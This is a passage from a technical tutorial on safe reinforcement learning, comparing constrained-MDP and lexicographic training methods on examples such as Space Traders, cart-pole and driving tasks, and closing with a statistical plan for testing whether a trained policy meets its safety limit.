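In Space Traders without discounting, let a failed mission have a cost of 1, and set the budget to 0.12. Direct at A has an expected cost of 0.1, so a ship that takes it and reaches B has a remaining budget of 0 + 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02 and must return by Indirect. The agent therefore selects DI, as it can under the recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues. But that constraint requires the designer to assign a cost to every ship that takes a risk, whether or not it fails. Here the update subtracts the action's expected cost, so the designer can assign a cost only to the ships that fail. A budget of 0.05 gives II, and a budget of 0.15 gives TI.

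The method can lower the best achievable return. Teleport at A has an expected cost of 0.15, so with a budget of 0.12 the method excludes it, even as part of a mixture. The best return is then −14.5, whereas a CMDP solver could reach −11.2. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can be stricter than the original limit when outcomes are random. In a small grid world where they could calculate the true optimum, the loss was slight.

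They compared BCRL with other methods that accept any budget. The table gives average reward and then average cost, where a cost of 1 means exactly on budget:

| Tasks | CDT | CAPS | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Safety Gym tasks | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.57 |
| 8 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.58, 0.67 |
| 9 driving tasks | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.38, 0.54 | 0.69, 0.81 |

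BCRL is within budget on average in all three groups, and on the driving tasks its reward is by far the highest of the methods that stay within budget. Another method, LSPC, had a slightly higher reward on those tasks (0.74), but its average cost of 1.24 was over budget. However, each result combines three different budgets, so a low cost at a loose budget can hide a violation at a tight one. BCRL's costs also vary widely. On one button-pressing task, the average was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results were far over budget.

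*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on varied cost targets helps agents follow a budget even in tasks unlike those they trained on. With any method, each budget produces a different policy, and good behavior at a budget of 25 is no evidence of good behavior at 5. The designer should test the agent at every budget operators will be able to select, and block the rest.

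## Training a policy and checking it against the threshold

After the designer chooses a threshold, an algorithm has to find a policy that meets it, usually without knowing the transition probabilities. The algorithm's safety estimates can be wrong, so the designer needs to test the finished policy separately.

### Training for a CMDP

Most constrained learning methods repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the task reward and the safety reward separately.
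2. Estimate J_S from the batch.
3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises J_R + λJ_S.
4. Raise the multiplier λ if J_S is below τ and lower it if J_S is above, but never below zero.

Convergence proofs often require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is nearly optimal for the current λ each time λ changes. Skalse and colleagues make this assumption for the version of their lexicographic method that uses multipliers.

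### Training for a lexicographic objective

Lexicographic Q-learning filters actions by their estimated safety. The thresholded version compares each estimate with τ, and the strict version by Skalse and colleagues compares it with the best estimate in that state. During training, the agent picks a random action with a small probability to keep exploring. When it updates its task estimate, it assumes that its next action will also pass the safety filter. Otherwise the estimate would include rewards from actions that the filter forbids.

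Tercan and Prabhu point out that the Bellman optimality equation, which justifies Q-learning's step-by-step updates, doesn't hold for thresholded objectives, so the thresholded version loses Q-learning's guarantees. Filtering also requires a list of actions to check, which is awkward for continuous actions such as steering angles.

Gradient projection avoids the list. Let g_S and g_R be the gradients of the two returns, that is, the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises J_S and J_R fastest. A small step in direction d changes J_S in proportion to the dot product g_S · d. *LPPG-RL* chooses the direction closest to g_R for which this product is not negative. With one safety objective, the answer is

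d = g_R + λ g_S, where λ = max(0, −(g_S · g_R) / |g_S|²).

Suppose the safety gradient is g_S = (1, 0) and the task gradient is g_R = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so a step along g_R would reduce safety. The formula gives λ = 1 and d = g_R + λg_S = (0, 2), which improves the task and leaves safety unchanged. As in the CMDP loop, the update direction is a weighted sum of the two gradients. The CMDP weight builds up from past violations, while λ here depends only on how much the gradients conflict at the current step.

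If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, d is zero and training stops. *LPPG-RL* therefore chooses at random, before each update, how far down the ranking to go, so some updates train only the top objective and others train all of them. With several objectives the projection has no simple formula, so the method projects onto each condition in turn until the direction stops changing. Finding a direction this way took 0.93 milliseconds with three objectives, compared with 18 or more for general-purpose solvers, but the speed advantage had disappeared by about 100 objectives.

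By default, *LPPG-RL* has no thresholds and makes no update that it estimates would reduce safety. An agent that had learned II in Space Traders would stay there, since every change of route lowers its chance of success. To use a threshold of 0.88, the designer would have to lift this restriction while J_S is above 0.88. Tercan and Prabhu's own projection method uses thresholds. It works on the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold while protecting the ones above it, and the designer can adjust how cautious that protection is.

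Other methods train in stages. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulate a vehicle that must reach a target without entering unsafe areas, with probability 0.6. The reward for success comes only at the end, so an untrained agent rarely receives it. They first train the agent with a large λ from starting points across the map, then from the real starting point, and finally adjust λ until the vehicle succeeds about 60% of the time.

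*LexiSafe*, which learns from recorded data, alternates between the two goals instead. In each training step of its single-cost version, one update lowers the cost and another raises the task return minus λ times the cost, where λ depends on a fixed cost limit. Both this method and the staged one therefore solve a constrained problem, and only their order of training is lexicographic.

*LexiSafe* also has theoretical guarantees, but they don't bound the cost of the final policy, which is the one a designer would deploy. One theorem bounds the cost of the policy from the cost phase, and another bounds the task return lost by the policy from the reward phase.

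### Direct comparisons

Five papers compare trained agents in ways relevant to choosing between the two formulations. In several, the methods solved different problems.

| Test | Compared with | Limit | Same problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | three constrained algorithms | cost of 10, 5 or 1 for the rivals, none for the lexicographic agents | no |
| *LPPG-RL* | two lexicographic algorithms | none stated | in name, but its scoring allows a tolerance |
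| *LexiSafe* | five methods for recorded data | one cost limit per task | mostly |
| *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* | a weighted sum | 5% of the time outside each range | no, though both aimed at 5% |
| Schmid and colleagues | dynamic programming | success probability of 0.6 | yes |

Skalse and colleagues (2022) compared lexicographic agents, which rank their objectives in a strict order, with three constrained algorithms. On CartSafe, where a cart has to stay in a safe region, the first constrained algorithm had to keep its expected cost at or below 10. The second had to keep its cost under 10 with a probability of at least 95%, and the third had target ranges for both cost and reward. The corresponding cost limits were 5 on the grid task and 1 on a driving task. The lexicographic agents instead had to make the cost as low as possible. If one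 agent finishes with a cost of 8 and another with a cost of 1 and less reward, both may have solved their own problems perfectly. A fairer test would have set the constrained algorithms' limit to the lowest cost that the lexicographic agents reached, or given the lexicographic agents a threshold of −10 on CartSafe, equivalent to a cost limit of 10.

In the driving task, a car crosses a busy intersection. Over ten runs per algorithm, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic agents move on to the second objective when the first is too hard. This would be a bad way for a real car to fail, because a rising task return could hide that safety training had achieved nothing.

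***LPPG-RL* (2025)** used only lexicographic methods as its main baselines, so its results don't show how lexicographic objectives compare with CMDPs. An agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten seeds after a million training steps. LPA is Tercan and Prabhu's projection method, and LPPO is the multiplier-based method of Skalse and colleagues.

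| Map | Method | Staying on the map (maximum 100) | Avoiding the obstacle (maximum 0) | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 | – |
| One goal | LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 | – |
| One goal | LPPG-PPO | 98 | 0 | 427 | – |
| Two goals | LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| Two goals | LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| Two goals | LPPG-PPO | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

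*LPPG-RL* ranks LPPG-PPO best on both maps because only that method completed every task. Under a strict order, LPPG-PPO would lose on both. The agent earns 1 for each of 100 steps on the map, and the episode ends if it leaves, so an average of 98 means that some episodes ended early. A strict order ranks 100 above 98 regardless of what happens with the obstacle. The paper's ranking makes sense only if the threshold for staying on the map is 96 or lower, but the paper never states such a threshold. It attributes the missing points to exploration noise, and a test with the noise switched off would show whether that is correct.

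The same issue arises in *LPPG-RL*, which compared its method with a standard weighted sum on a simulated humanoid over five seeds. The lexicographic agent earned more for moving forward (108 against 62) but slightly less for its top priority, staying upright (543 against 571), though the latter difference is well within the variation between runs.

*LexiSafe* (2026) comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of methods for a fixed limit. It covers 12 robot tasks, with five training seeds and 250 test episodes per task. Costs are fractions of the limit, so a value below 1 is within it.

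| Method | Tasks within the limit | Reward and cost, 5 Safety Gymnasium tasks | Reward and cost, 7 Bullet Safety Gym tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 9 of 12 | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.83 |
| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.46, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 12 of 12 | 0.77, 0.15 | 0.54, 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.79, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.50 |

(The average costs for BC-Safe are recalculated from its per-task results because the printed averages don't match them.) The other two methods, CPQ and COptiDICE, were within the limit on seven and four tasks respectively.

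Of the three methods that always met the limit, LexiSafe had the highest average reward but also the highest cost. On these averages, a thresholded order would rank LexiSafe first, while a strict order would rank FISOR first. FISOR enforces hard constraints, so some of its lost reward comes from a stricter specification. LSPC-O is the better comparison, and LexiSafe's lead over it is small on the first group of tasks and moderate on the second. On one swimming task, LexiSafe's average cost was 0.92, close enough to the limit that many single episodes may have exceeded it, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

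In the driving experiment, which had costs for crashes and speeding, LexiSafe met both limits whichever cost was ranked first. This is expected from the equivalence proved earlier, since some policy meets both limits. The experiment therefore shows that training followed the chosen order, but testing the ranking itself would require conflicting limits. The experiment again compared LexiSafe with a weighted sum, using weights of up to 5,000 on crashes, rather than with a CMDP method with two limits.

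**The cart-pole test (2020).** Giuseppi and Pietrabissa trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart with as little force as possible. The pole's angle and the cart's position each had to stay within a narrow range for all but a set percentage of the time. They trained one network for each cost and one for force, then combined them with the lexicographic rule. The results come from 100 episodes for each agent:

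| Agent | Time outside the angle range | Time outside the position range | Average force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle network only | 0.7% | 48.1% | 0.39 |
| Position network only | 15.6% | 0.2% | 2.97 |
| Lexicographic, 5% limits | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.39 |
| Lexicographic, 15% limits | 8.5% | 12.2% | 1.17 |
| Weighted sum, aimed at 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.54 |

With 5% limits, the lexicographic agent did better than the weighted sum in every column. But the weighted sum used fixed weights from a grid search, and Giuseppi and Pietrabissa acknowledge that finer tuning would improve it. The weighted-sum agent was also much safer than the limits required, and a CMDP method would have kept lowering the weights and saving force until the agent used more of its 5% allowance. The lexicographic agent left most of its allowance unused too, so neither result shows how little force is needed to stay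 within the limits. The lexicographic agent's more convincing advantage is that it needed no retraining when the limits changed from 5% to 15%.

**Schmid and colleagues (2026).** Their staged method can be compared with dynamic programming on the same problem. The figures are the average cost of successful trips:

| Map | Dynamic programming | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 |
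| Simple with a slit | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 7.04 | 9.31 |

Staged training had higher costs than dynamic programming on three of the four maps. It had lower costs on the first, which was possible because dynamic programming used a coarse grid and only 50 actions. On the second map, the trained agent never learned to take a risky shortcut through a narrow gap. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the order of training is responsible, because the agent starts from a very safe policy and moves only gradually toward a riskier one. A designer who trains for safety first should therefore check whether the agent has settled on a route safer than the threshold requires.

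Schmid and colleagues mainly object that the usual problem counts the cost of failed trips, so the vehicle can save energy by giving up. Under the standard chance-constrained problem, the average failed trip cost less than 1 on every map, mostly because the vehicle stayed near the start. Space Traders creates the same incentive. Schmid and colleagues instead minimize the cost of successful trips only, and they prove that the resulting problem is still a CMDP if the state includes the cost so far.

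### When violations cancel

Suppose a Lagrangian method trains an agent on Space Traders with τ = 0.88 and a step size of 10, and always finds the best deterministic policy for the current λ. Once λ is near its optimal value of 90, training goes around in a cycle:

| Update | λ | Policy | J_S | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 89.3 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
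| 4 | 89.9 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 90.2 | II | 1.00 | −1.2 |

After the fifth update, λ is back at 89.0. J_S averages exactly 0.88 over the cycle, so the average violation is zero. But four of the five policies miss the threshold, so a designer who stops training at a random point and keeps the latest policy has an 80% chance of getting TI.

The average does not show this because the surplus of 0.12 from II cancels four shortfalls of 0.03. Summing max(0, τ − J_S) instead prevents the cancellation. Each cycle then adds 0.12, so the total grows for as long as training continues.

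The average does describe a real policy, though, the optimal 80/20 mixture of TI and II from earlier. To use it, the designer has to deploy the whole mixture or a single policy with the same average visit frequencies. Averaging the neural networks' parameters is not equivalent. If the policy must be deterministic, saving every policy from the cycle helps little, because II is the only one that meets the threshold. DI, the best deterministic policy, never appears because no weight selects it.

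Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that classical Lagrangian methods give guarantees in the limit or on average but allow violations during learning. Their own algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of each policy's cost to guarantee, with high probability, that every policy it runs is within the limits. The designer must already know a strictly safe policy and its cost. In driving, this could be a cautious rule-based controller. Without that knowledge, a version of the algorithm first has to find such a policy, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

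These guarantees matter most if the agent trains in the real world, where violations during training do harm. But they apply only to each policy's expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit even when Li and colleagues would count zero violations.

### What a safety value measures

Q-learning normally estimates the return from an action by assuming the agent will make the best choices afterward. For a safety value, these are the safest choices. The estimate therefore shows whether the agent can still be safe after the action, but not whether it will be.

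Under a strict order the two are the same, because the agent always takes one of the safest actions. They differ once a threshold or slack lets the agent choose a less safe action. This is how the separately trained networks in the earlier Space Traders example allowed Direct on both legs.

The problem does apply to the cart-pole method. When Giuseppi and Pietrabissa train a network for one of the constraints, its target uses the lowest estimated cost over all actions in the next state, but the deployed agent may choose a different action, such as one that uses less force.

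In the worst case, such an agent could break its limit all the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, a limit of 5% becomes a discounted cost of 10. Suppose the cart is just outside its range and could return in one step. Waiting one more step before returning has a discounted cost of about 2, which is below 10, so waiting is allowed. The same holds at every later step, so the cart could stay outside forever, with a discounted cost of 200, even though each decision met the limit.

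The actual agent stayed within its limits, but probably not because this test works as intended. With the position network alone, the cart was outside the range only 0.2% of the time, a discounted cost of about 0.4. Some action should therefore have passed the test at nearly every step. Yet with 5% limits, the agent fell back on the position network in 85% of steps, which happens only when no action passes. Either the network greatly overestimated the cost, or the test was stricter in practice than the paper's formula. The good safety results may be due in large part to these unintended fallbacks, and a more accurate network could make the agent less safe.

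A designer can instead learn the value of the policy the agent actually follows, by updating each estimate from the agent's next action. Skalse and colleagues allow this kind of update, known as SARSA, but with a fixed threshold it can lead to the endless switching that Lee and colleagues describe. It is more reliable to finish training, freeze the policy and measure its safety by running it. The value of the safest continuation is still useful for deciding when to hand over to a backup controller, provided that the backup does take over.

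### A test plan

The designer should test the policy exactly as it will be deployed, with the same amount of randomness and the same fallback rules. The test episodes must also be new. Suppose a designer saves 20 policies during training, each of which violates the limit in 1% of episodes, and tries each one for 100 episodes. Each policy has a 37% chance of showing no violations, so at least one almost certainly will. That policy must be tested again on new episodes before anyone can trust the result.

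For a limit on the average, the main figure is the mean cost with a confidence interval. The mean can be misleading if high costs are rare. A policy that costs 30,000 in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, and nothing otherwise, has an expected cost of 30, which is over a limit of 25. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test episodes will have no cost. The designer should also work out the highest cost an episode could have, and report the worst episodes individually and the average of the worst 1% or 5%.

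For a limit on single episodes, the main figure is the share of episodes over the limit. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. A hundred clean episodes can therefore support a limit of 3%, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean episodes. A few violations don't rule out the limit, but they make the test longer:

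| Violations in the test | Episodes needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The designer has to set the number of test episodes in advance, because someone who keeps extending the test until the results look good will eventually approve some policies that are over the limit.

A policy whose failure rate is close to the limit needs a large test, even if the limit is loose. DI fails in 10% of missions and the limit is 12%, so the company needs roughly 1,600 test missions to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that DI meets the limit. II never fails, so 25 missions would be enough.

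Separating results by starting state shows whether a good average depends on easy starts. The bound of 3/n then applies to each state, with n counting only the episodes that start there. If 3,000 clean episodes are divided equally among ten starting states, each state has 300 episodes and an upper bound of 1%, compared with 0.1% overall. A designer whose limit applies to every starting state needs 3,000 clean episodes from each to reach the 0.1% bound, or a good reason to believe that some states are equally safe.

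The report should also give task return separately for successful and failed episodes, since a policy can raise its average return by failing quickly, as DI does in Space Traders.

All of these figures describe one trained policy. To judge a training method, the designer has to train several policies from different random seeds, because episodes from the same policy share its faults. The 250 test episodes per task in *LexiSafe* come from five trained agents, so they are much better evidence about those agents than about how a sixth would behave. The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the test. Three thousand clean episodes in a simulator support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in that simulator, but the designer still needs real trials to find out whether it omits a hazard.
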